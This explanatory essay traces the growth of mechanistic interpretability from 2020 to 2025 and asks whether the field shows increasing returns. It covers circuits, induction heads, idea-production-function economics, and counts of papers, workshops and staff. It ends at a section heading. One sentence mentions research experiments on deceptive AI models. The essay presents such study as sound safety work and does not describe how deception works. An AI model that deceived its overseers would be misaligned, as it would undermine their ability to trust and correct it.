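# The growth of mechanistic interpretability and the case for increasing returns in a research field

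## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it began

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out which computations it performs. Engineers choose the network's general shape and a training procedure, but they don't write the computations themselves. The procedure tunes a very large set of numbers until the network does its task well, which leaves the engineers with a program that works but no explanation of how. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the research to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The motive was safety, because people keep finding capabilities in large language models, some of them harmful, years after training. A handful of researchers did this work in 2020, and it had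 grown into a large subfield by 2025.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies every number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero:

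a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and a is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the weights to a program's compiled instructions and the neurons, roughly, to the variables those instructions operate on.

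The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, one per neuron, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of neurons, and the simplest direction is a single neuron.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The model carries one vector per token from the first layer to the last, and each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The layers alternate between two types. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. The model converts the final vectors into a score for every possible next token.

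An attention head does two things. For each token i it computes a set of numbers Aᵢⱼ, which add up to one and fix how much token i draws on each token j up to that point in the text. Then it adds to token i's vector the sum

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector of token j and M is a matrix of the head's own weights. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the two halves come apart cleanly: A settles where the information comes from, M settles what the head copies and in what form, and a researcher can study either without the other.

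### Features and circuits

The field's working vocabulary of features and circuits comes from *Zoom In*, an essay on image recognition by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and used these terms to describe what they found.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. Formally, it is one number that depends on the input. In practice, Olah and colleagues treated features as directions in a layer's activations, and often as single neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

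Their car detector shows both. A neuron in one of the later middle layers of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Among its inputs are neurons from earlier layers that respond to windows and to wheels. Each neuron in this kind of network covers a small patch of the image, so its weights have positions within the patch, and here the positive weights from the window features sit at the top and those from the wheel features at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the input neurons respond to can read the rule straight off the weights: a car is windows above wheels. The reading is also open to test, because a researcher who has understood a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. (One layer further on the picture gets messier. The network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, an instance of what Olah and colleagues named superposition.)

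From cases like this they drew three claims, which they labelled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

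The evidence for the three claims was uneven. Olah and colleagues offered seven separate lines of evidence for curve detectors, their most carefully studied example. In one, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the trained one. This is good evidence that some features and circuits are real, but it doesn't show how much of a network consists of them. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks, but had not yet made a systematic comparison.

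Universality is the claim with the most bearing on how a research field grows. If the same circuits recur across models, one group's finding saves the next group work. Olah and colleagues imagined a sort of periodic table of visual features that everyone could consult. Otherwise, researchers must pick a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year."

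Finding circuits is still one of the field's main goals. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, researchers kept most of a language model's weights at zero so that each neuron had only a few connections and the model's circuits were easier to follow.

### From image networks to language models

Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, began trying to trace neurons back to their weights in 2018. At that time, most interpretability work on image classifiers produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's classification. Several papers had questioned whether these maps showed anything reliable. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reproduces Olah's recollection that a senior colleague at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, told him on a walk that "all interpretability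 is bullshit", with saliency maps in mind. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", at first without a careful definition, so that people with this view would see that his work was different and take another look.

The work appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal, as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles. Distill estimated that InceptionV1 had around 10,000 neurons, a large number but one that a group could still study, and invited outsiders to join through an open chat channel. *Zoom In* opened the thread on 10 March 2020. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) published the last article, *Weight Banding*, on 8 April 2021, and in it they named the small scale of circuits as one of the approach's major limitations.

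Researchers from the thread then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and began studying language models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website of articles and tools that began in December 2021, describes itself as building heavily on the Distill work. The two projects shared ideas more than people. Of the nine people named in the Distill thread's citation, only Olah is among the 25 authors of the first Anthropic paper, although several of his co-authors on that paper had read and commented on *Zoom In* as colleagues.

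In that first paper, Elhage and colleagues found that the circuits approach needed considerable rethinking, because image networks like InceptionV1 have nothing like an attention head. They therefore started with transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers. In the two-layer models, they found a circuit they called an induction head. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, a head in the first layer has already added information to the vector for "Okafor" that the preceding token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "Okafor" and raises its score as the next word. The circuit needs two heads in sequence, so it never forms in a one-layer model.

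Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made little headway in understanding MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The researchers who were already there

Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field concerned with computers and human language, were already working on the interpretability of language models. They had published analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. One of their standard tools was the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to see whether a property such as a word's part of speech can be recovered from them. They also examined attention patterns and single neurons. In 2018 they founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which soon ranked among the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and in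 2020 the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. Interpretability was therefore an established specialty within NLP nearly two years before Anthropic's paper on transformers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits approach was new within computer vision, but that in language its goals and methods directly continued existing work. Elhage and colleagues cited earlier studies of attention heads but said their own goal was different. They wanted to explain the computation from end to end, while most of their predecessors had described which tokens a head attends to. Both positions have some merit. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with going beyond its predecessors, because it explained how pairs of heads interact. They object more strongly to the papers that followed, whose writers often seemed unaware of anything before 2021 and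 reinvented probes and other existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe write as participants, since both had published on the NLP side, though they took comments from Olah and from Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Anthropic paper.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

The two communities now studied the same models with overlapping methods, and the word "mechanistic" no longer clearly separated them. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word, two for a kind of research and two for a group of people.

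In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), known as ROME, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, then altered the fact by changing weights there. They searched using activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the network has a causal role in the answer.

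| Sense | What it covers | Does ROME count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, between input and output | Yes, for the patching experiments |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No, in Nanda's classification |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models | Yes |

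In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide for newcomers, Nanda describes the field as the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks, but he leaves the ROME paper outside it. He does so even though he credits ROME with activation patching and counts that technique as mechanistic. (The technique predates ROME; Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first uses on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of them from BlackboxNLP.) According to Nanda, the field's culture and research taste set it apart. Jacob Andreas, another researcher who works on language models, publicly wondered whether the distinction was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

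A stricter technical standard would not make the two groupings match again. Some researchers want to reserve the term for explanations that cover the complete causal path from input to output. Even induction heads would not qualify, because the circuit does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how it gets from the attended token to its final prediction. Most of the community's early work would also be excluded. The community's members have also resumed using gradient-based attribution, the family of methods behind saliency maps, so the contrast that Olah coined the term to draw has faded too.

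These different senses of the term make the field hard to measure. Under either technical sense, Meng and his co-authors count as members, along with many people who had published at NLP venues since 2016, so the field was already sizeable at the start of 2020. The narrow cultural sense includes only a few people around Olah at that point, which makes any later growth look enormous. Counting papers that carry the label has another problem, because usage has drifted towards the broad cultural sense and some of the increase will come from people who renamed what they were already doing.

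Even an exact count of researchers would not show whether the growth of mechanistic interpretability made them more productive. Newcomers may bring concepts, tools and findings that make everyone else's work easier, or they may spend their time rediscovering what somebody published five years earlier. The number of papers goes up in both cases. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with the popularity of interpretability as a whole, but in the same paper they blame the split between the communities for duplicated research.

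## What increasing returns in a research field would mean

People who compare social problems to decide where another researcher or donation would do the most good usually consider a crowded field a poor choice. Many score each problem on importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how few resources it already receives. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, uses a formula that defines neglectedness as one divided by those resources. If two problems score the same on everything else, a researcher who joins a field of ten people counts for ten times as much as one who joins a field of a hundred. A 2020 forum thread, *A cause can be too neglected*, points out that the formula is justified by diminishing returns but doesn't model them.

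Anyone who thinks mechanistic interpretability had increasing returns is claiming that, for a while at least, this reckoning was wrong for it.

### Why extra people usually add less

The usual justification is that researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gave the idea a precise form. Suppose a field contains ten problems that take a month of work each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest solve the first ten in 10 months of work, the next ten in another 100 and the last ten in another 1,000. Each batch brings the same benefit at ten times the cost of the one before, so the total benefit B grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work R:

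B = a ln R + b

The next month of work adds about a/R, which halves whenever the work already done doubles, as in the 80,000 Hours formula.

The argument assumes that problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. It doesn't assume that researchers plan well. In a companion post, *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt got roughly the same curve whether researchers chose the problems with the best value for effort, took the easiest problem first, or worked on everything at once.

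Under the law, if a field's resources grow exponentially, its output per year stays constant, so output per researcher falls as fast as headcount rises. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that Nicholas Rescher had already reached the law in 1978. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and he deduced the logarithmic relationship from that.

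Cotton-Barratt says the theory breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors. The study found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. A square-root relationship still means diminishing returns, since ten times as many people give only about 3.2 times as many first-rate contributors.

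A better reason to expect an exception is that every problem in the model has a fixed difficulty, so solving one never makes another easier. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, expects many interventions to have increasing returns at first, because people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale. He also warns that the resources a cause already has are easy to measure, but that it is hard to infer from them how much good further resources would do. Donny Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits the presumption of diminishing returns to work whose benefits are modular, additive and independent, such as giving out bed nets against malaria, and expects that spillovers can produce increasing returns elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability seems less like giving out bed nets, at least if the universality claim holds and one group can build on another's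 circuits.

### Output, headcount and elasticity

Let N be the number of researchers in a field and Y their output over a year, in some stated unit such as confirmed findings. Three quantities follow:

- The average product, Y/N, is output per researcher.
- The marginal product, dY/dN, is what one more researcher adds to the total, including any change in what everyone else produces.
- The elasticity, d ln Y / d ln N, is the percentage rise in output for each one per cent rise in researchers. It equals the marginal product divided by the average product.

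A field has increasing returns when the elasticity is above 1. The marginal product is then larger than the average product, so each newcomer raises the average.

Suppose a field grows from 10 researchers to 100 while its output grows from 10 findings a year to 150. The elasticity over the whole interval is ln 15 / ln 10, or about 1.176, and output per researcher rises from 1 to 1.5. If the elasticity is the same at the end of the interval, one more researcher adds 1.176 × 1.5, or about 1.76 findings a year. A typical newcomer's own work accounts for 1.5 of them. The other 0.26 measure the complementarity between researchers. They appear in colleagues' work, so a funder who looked only at the newcomer's publications would miss them.

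Output per researcher can rise even when each recruit adds no more than the last. Suppose four people must spend all their time maintaining shared equipment and everyone else produces two findings a year. Total output is 2(N − 4), so output per researcher rises from 1.2 at ten people to 1.92 at a hundred, although every recruit adds exactly two. The average rises because the four maintainers become a smaller share of the field. This counts as increasing returns under the definition above, but the gain from each recruit to the average shrinks as the field grows, because the average can't exceed two.

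Researchers who study science itself have estimated such elasticities. In *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2017) found power laws linking a field's publications, citations and references to its number of authors, in physics, mathematics and economics among others. In a power law, the exponent is the elasticity. Bettencourt and colleagues (2008) compared new publications with new authors and found exponents that indicated increasing returns in some fields and decreasing returns in others. Increasing returns are therefore plausible, at least when the output is papers.

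Whether a field shows increasing returns can depend on which output is measured. Citations per researcher, for example, can rise without anyone understanding more. In a field of ten people, most of a paper's references are to work outside the field, but as the field grows, more of them can be to work inside it.

Measures of research productivity can disagree widely, as they do for computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Productivity therefore fell sharply when measured in doublings. But density that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 grows about three million-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Interpretability has no agreed unit of output, and a count of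 papers, a count of explained circuits and a judgement about how much of a model anyone understands could easily show different trends.

How researchers are counted also matters. In the 2017 working paper behind that article, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that a less able, lower-paid recruit counted as less than one researcher. A plain headcount counts everyone equally, so output per head can fall when a field takes in many students, even if nobody has become less productive.

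### Working at the same time and building on earlier work

An elasticity doesn't show where the extra output came from. Growth economists have a formula that helps here, the idea production function. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the evidence from industrialised economies contradicted earlier models, in which more research led to permanently faster growth, and proposed a modified version. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, sets out the function in this form, with N here standing for research labour adjusted for skill:

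new knowledge per year = ν × N^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge that already exists, and ν (nu) is a constant that covers everything else.

The exponent λ measures how the output of new knowledge changes when more people work at the same time with the same stock of knowledge. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the new knowledge. Duplicated work lowers λ. Suppose 50 problems are open and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others chose. Ten researchers will cover about 9 different problems and a hundred will cover about 43, which gives a λ of roughly 0.68. Conversation between researchers can raise λ. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so λ could exceed 1 if every pair had the same chance of a useful exchange. In practice, nobody has time to talk with 99 colleagues, so the benefit per person should level off.

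Bloom and colleagues found no consensus on λ. They assumed a value of 1, checked their results at 0.75, and noted that the economist Michael Kremer had considered values above 1 because of network effects. They also expected duplication to be a bigger problem when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, which is a reason to be cautious about a field that grew as quickly as mechanistic interpretability.

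The exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect of existing results on the productivity of later researchers. Past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries, so each new one takes longer. The exponent is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is. Cotton-Barratt's model includes only the second effect.

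Jones traces the importance of accumulated knowledge to what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Any number of people can use the explanation of induction heads at once, whereas a microscope serves one laboratory at a time. Nonrivalry alone doesn't determine the sign of φ, because an idea that everyone can use can still be no help in finding the next one.

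If most of a field's researchers left, the field would in the short run lose the gains that come through λ, which depend on how many people are working now, but keep those that come through φ, because the results would still be in print. A field can also borrow results from its neighbours, so φ can raise its output even if it contributed little to A. For instance, some of the knowledge available to mechanistic interpretability came from NLP researchers.

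Jones shows that over a long period of steady growth, the stock of knowledge rises in proportion to N^(λ/(1−φ)), provided φ is below 1. With λ at 0.8 and φ at 0.5, the exponent is 1.6, so a field can have increasing returns over decades even if researchers get in each other's way each year. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes the growth of whole economies as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth of research effort. Five years is far too short for a field to settle into steady growth.

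The historical record gives little reason to expect research productivity to rise. It fell in 20 of the 21 series that Bloom and colleagues assembled, which cover the American economy, chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. The exception was one of two measures for cotton. However, most of these are mature industries, and most of the outputs are rates of proportional improvement, which is a demanding standard. The record is therefore better evidence of what eventually happens to a field than of what happens in its first few years.

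That leaves ν, which changes when something outside the field changes. Coding assistants, cheaper computing or better language models to study could make researchers more productive even if the field had never grown. The invented field's fifteenfold rise in output fits any of the three explanations in this table, all of which assume that researchers and accumulated results both grow tenfold.

| Story | Effect of more researchers | Effect of accumulated results | Effect of outside changes | Total |
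|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from working at the same time (λ = 1.18, φ = 0) | ×15 | ×1 | ×1 | ×15 |
| Gains from earlier results (λ = 0.8, φ = 0.38) | ×6.3 | ×2.4 | ×1 | ×15 |
| Better models to study (λ = 0.8, φ = 0) | ×6.3 | ×1 | ×2.4 | ×15 |

In the last row, the field has diminishing returns even though output per researcher rose by half. An elasticity calculated from two dates includes the effect of everything that changed between them, so a value above 1 is only initial evidence of increasing returns until outside changes are ruled out as the cause.

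### How a field can grow without becoming more productive

People often take rapid growth itself as a sign of increasing returns. A small model of entry shows why that is a mistake.

Suppose people must prepare before joining a field, and preparation gets easier as the field grows because there are more mentors, written introductions and jobs. Suppose also that preparation takes 900/N weeks when the field has N members. Each year 40 people consider joining, and the longest they are willing to prepare is spread evenly between 0 and 50 weeks. One in five members leaves each year.

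At 20 members, preparation takes 45 weeks. Only a tenth of the candidates will accept that, so 4 people join each year and 4 leave. This is the field's critical mass. Below 20 members, more people leave than join, and the field shrinks to nothing. Above 20, it grows until it reaches 180 members, when preparation takes 5 weeks and the 36 people who join each year match the 36 who leave.

If the field instead starts with 10 members, preparation takes 90 weeks, so nobody joins unaided. Suppose a funder pays for ten extra places a year for two years, which brings the field to 18 members after the first year and 24 after the second. The field then keeps growing without funding, to 30, 40, 54, 70, 86 and, in the eighth year, 100 members.

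This is the same tenfold rise as in the earlier example, and nothing in the model makes anyone better at research. If every member always produces one finding a year, output rises from 10 to 100, the elasticity is exactly 1 and output per researcher stays flat. If newcomers duplicate each other's work, output per researcher falls, but headcount follows the same path as long as candidates respond only to the cost of joining. The funder's two years of support succeeded in producing a field that sustains itself, but each researcher in it achieves no more than each of the first ten did.

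Increasing returns can also exist without growth. Each added colleague might make the others in a laboratory more productive, but the laboratory will not grow if it has no money for another post. In a real field, recruitment feedback and increasing returns may also reinforce each other, when rising productivity attracts recruits. The two therefore need separate evidence.

### What each hypothesis predicts

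Headcount is the easiest evidence to measure but the least informative, because several of the hypotheses fit the same growth curve. Reuse of earlier work is better evidence if it saved researchers effort, as when a new project starts from an existing method or shared software. A citation in an introduction may be only a courtesy. Comparing the field with similar topics helps test for outside causes. For example, if better language models drove the growth, other research on the same models should have grown at about the same time. More than one hypothesis can be true at once, so the predictions below describe what each would produce if it dominated.

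| Hypothesis | Headcount | Output per researcher | Reuse of earlier work | Comparable topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding (λ below 1, φ zero or negative) | May still grow, for other reasons | Falls as people join | Saves little; duplication is common | Smaller topics get more from each recruit |
| Gains from working at the same time (λ above 1) | No growth guaranteed | Rises with the current number of researchers and drops if they leave | Mostly exchange between people working at the same time | Topics that stay small miss the gain |
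| Gains from accumulated results (φ well above 0) | No growth guaranteed | Keeps rising even if headcount levels off, and survives departures | Later projects take less time because they build on older results | Gain only if they can use the same results |
| Recruitment feedback alone | Keeps growing after special support ends, once past critical mass | Flat or falling | Newcomers rely on introductory material, but research projects get no cheaper | Stay small if they are hard to enter, even if the research is promising |
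| Outside changes (a rise in ν) | Follows the timing of the outside change | Rises at the same time in large and small groups | No particular change within the field | Grow together if the same change affects them |

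## How much the field grew from 2020 to 2025

Nobody keeps a register of mechanistic interpretability researchers, so estimates of the field's growth rely on counts of papers, workshops and organisations. These counts all rise steeply, but they give different sizes for the field. Counts of papers for 2025 are 33, 100 or 657, depending on the source and the definition of mechanistic interpretability.

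### Papers posted online

The longest series comes from arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, often before peer review. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history, counts the arXiv papers from each year whose title or abstract mentions mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing. There were about 34 in 2020, 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.)

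That is a nineteenfold rise in five years, or about 81% a year on average. The count grew by only 17% in 2022, then by 54% in 2023, 106% in 2024 and 156% in 2025. More than half of the papers in the series therefore date from 2025.

NLP researchers had been using probes for years, so some of the 34 papers from 2020 probably had nothing to do with the circuits work, which makes the growth look smaller than it was. The label later became fashionable, which has the opposite effect. The count also depends heavily on the search terms. Dropping the bare word "interpretability" from an earlier version of the search cut it severalfold. *A genealogy* therefore treats the shape of the curve as more reliable than the numbers.

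A second search, done for the same history, counted papers on AI safety as a whole. Their number grew from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, nearly elevenfold, while the number of interpretability papers grew by a factor of 9.5. The two searches used different phrases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that interpretability grew faster than the rest of AI safety.

### Papers at the main conferences

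Conference papers have passed peer review, and conferences publish how many they accept, so we can calculate the field's share of accepted papers as well as the number. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for general machine learning. A program used each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords to pick out the phrases that best represented it, then merged variants of the same phrase.

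| Year | Papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of papers grew 7.7-fold from 2023 to 2025, and their share of all conference papers grew 4.7-fold. At its 2023 share, the topic would have had about 21 papers in 2025, so the expansion of the conferences explains very little of the increase. This part of Khanbayov and Kurban's analysis covers only topics that first reached three papers in a year between 2022 and 2024, so no more than two papers a year used the keyword in 2020 and 2021.

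The count of a hundred papers for 2025 is probably too low. The dataset leaves out workshops and the "findings" track (a second tier of accepted papers). The program also misses a paper about circuits if its title and keywords describe the work in other terms.

Renaming inflates the count, but it probably doesn't explain most of the rise. The yearly count for the broader keyword "interpretability" reached 4.4 times its 2022 level, when it should have stalled if people had only switched to "mechanistic interpretability". Khanbayov and Kurban also found no similar topic shrinking to offset the growth. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but when they tested their method for spotting rising topics on past data, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge.

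*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted papers without relying on the label. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety and assigned 657 of these to interpretability, the largest of 17 areas. (The match with the 657 arXiv papers of 2025 is a coincidence.) In 2023 interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, research on making networks resist inputs designed to fool them.

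The yearly totals for safety papers show roughly when the interpretability papers appeared:

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2023, so at least 442 of the 657 interpretability papers, about two thirds, must date from 2024 or later.

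This count also has errors. "Interpretability" here includes any attempt to understand a model that was classified as relevant to safety, whether or not the researchers looked for mechanisms. Explainable AI was a separate class outside safety, so a careful study of a circuit could end up there if its abstract didn't mention risks. The boundary between the two classes is fuzzy, but the classifier's reasoning for each paper is public, so others can check it. Missing papers are a smaller concern, because for 2025 this dataset and Khanbayov and Kurban's agree to within about 1% on how many papers the three conferences accepted.

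### Databases and reading lists

Searches of general scientific databases find far fewer papers. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. This is again a rise of about 7.7 times in two years, but the base is so small that a few more or fewer papers would change the figure. The same index listed 1,963 papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024, about twice as many as in 2022. Mechanistic interpretability was therefore still a very small part of research on explaining AI outside the machine-learning conferences.

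Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two faults of such searches. The searches miss relevant papers that don't use the phrase, along with everything researchers published on blogs and forums, where much of the early work appeared. They also return unrelated papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers have their own mechanistic explanations. A search of the medical database PubMed returned, for example, a study of brain tumours that combined machine learning with mechanistic models. The Web of Science figures are also inconsistent. A search on 17 April 2025 returned 24 papers in total, but the yearly figures add up to 35. Papers may have entered the index between searches, though the article doesn't explain the difference.

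The lowest figure for 2025 comes from a hand-picked list of papers. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists 33 papers under "reverse engineering". The heading covers work that breaks a model into circuits, describes what the parts compute and tests the description by intervening on the model, which is close to the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". Another 20 papers, on reading a model's knowledge from its activations and on detecting lies, appear under separate headings.

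The counts of 33 and 657 papers differ by a factor of about twenty, which is as much as the arXiv count has grown since 2020. Comparing an early figure from a narrow count with a late figure from a broad one could therefore produce almost any growth rate.

### Workshops

Mechanistic interpretability had no academic workshop until 2024. The forum post *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announced the first and called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy. The second, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. That figure is good evidence of interest but a poor estimate of the number of researchers, since people already at a large conference can drop in on a workshop outside their specialty.

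Submission counts are hard to compare across years because the rules changed. The organisers of the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. Two years later, they welcomed papers already accepted at the main ICML conference, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*. The looser rule could raise the number of submissions even if nobody did any more research, and anyone who adds workshop papers to conference papers would count some of them twice. Proposals for workshops on all topics also increased, with ICML (2026) receiving 247, up from about 150 a year earlier.

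### People and organisations

There is much less evidence about how many people work in the field. In September 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum posted a list of technical AI safety organisations, with an estimate of the full-time-equivalent staff at each. The estimates for the ten organisations under "interpretability" add up to 122, about a fifth of the 620 for all the active organisations on the list.

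| Founded | Organisations labelled "interpretability" | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic (40) | 40 |
| 2022 | David Bau's group (12), Tegmark group (5) | 17 |
| 2023 | Timaeus (8) | 8 |
| 2024 | Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4), Simplex (2), Decode Research (2) | 57 |

*A genealogy* also reports a record number of new AI safety organisations in 2024, with 24 founded. But its data on new organisations came from an analysis of the field's growth on the same forum, apparently this same analysis, so it can't independently confirm the burst.

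The total of 122 is uncertain because each organisation has only one label. Google DeepMind's 30 people appear under "miscellaneous", though the company published Gemma Scope, a large open set of sparse autoencoders, in 2024. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability staff, though the company also does other safety research, such as experiments on deceptive models. The estimates came from web searches, an AI research tool and the organisations' websites. When the list appeared, a researcher at one of the listed centres replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10.

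Most academics are missing too. Only two of the ten organisations are university groups, and the list leaves out people who work on interpretability outside organisations known for AI safety, who may well be the majority. A further analysis in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked safety papers for ties to a set list of safety organisations and funders. It found ties for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The analysis misses some ties, including an estimated 10% of affiliations, and it covers all of AI safety. But if interpretability is at all similar, a list of safety organisations will leave out most of the people who publish on it, and a larger proportion every year.

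The list can't show growth over time either, because it has only one headcount for each organisation. Adding up the headcounts of the organisations that existed in each year would give 40 people in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024, but this would count Anthropic's full 2025 interpretability staff in the year it was founded. The total for 2020 would be zero, although Olah and his colleagues published *Zoom In* that year.

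There seems to be no headcount from 2020. The nearest substitute is the nine people named in the citation for Distill's Circuits thread. Going from nine to 122 would be about a fourteenfold rise, but it compares the contributors to one project with the estimated staff of ten organisations. A reasonable estimate is that the core community grew roughly tenfold or more, though these figures don't support anything more precise.

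### How far the counts agree

The three yearly keyword counts differ widely in size but much less in how fast they grew.

| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers (*A genealogy of AI safety*) | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | ×2.1 |
| Papers at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | ×2.1 |
| Web of Science papers (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | ×2.6 |

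All three counts at least doubled in 2024, and the two that continue into 2025 grew even faster that year. Most of the growth in the classified conference papers also came in 2024 or later. This agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real, but the counts aren't fully independent, because many conference papers are also on arXiv and all three searches depend heavily on the same phrase.

The circuits work began in 2020, but most of the papers came four or five years later, so an explanation has to account for the delay as well as the size of the growth. The delay may partly reflect how long newcomers take to learn the methods and get a paper through review.

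The data lack a consistent yearly count of researchers. The paper counts are yearly but don't show how many different people wrote the papers, and the organisation list gives a headcount for only one date. Dividing papers by headcount would not give a meaningful figure for output per researcher.

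## Shared concepts: features, circuits and superposition

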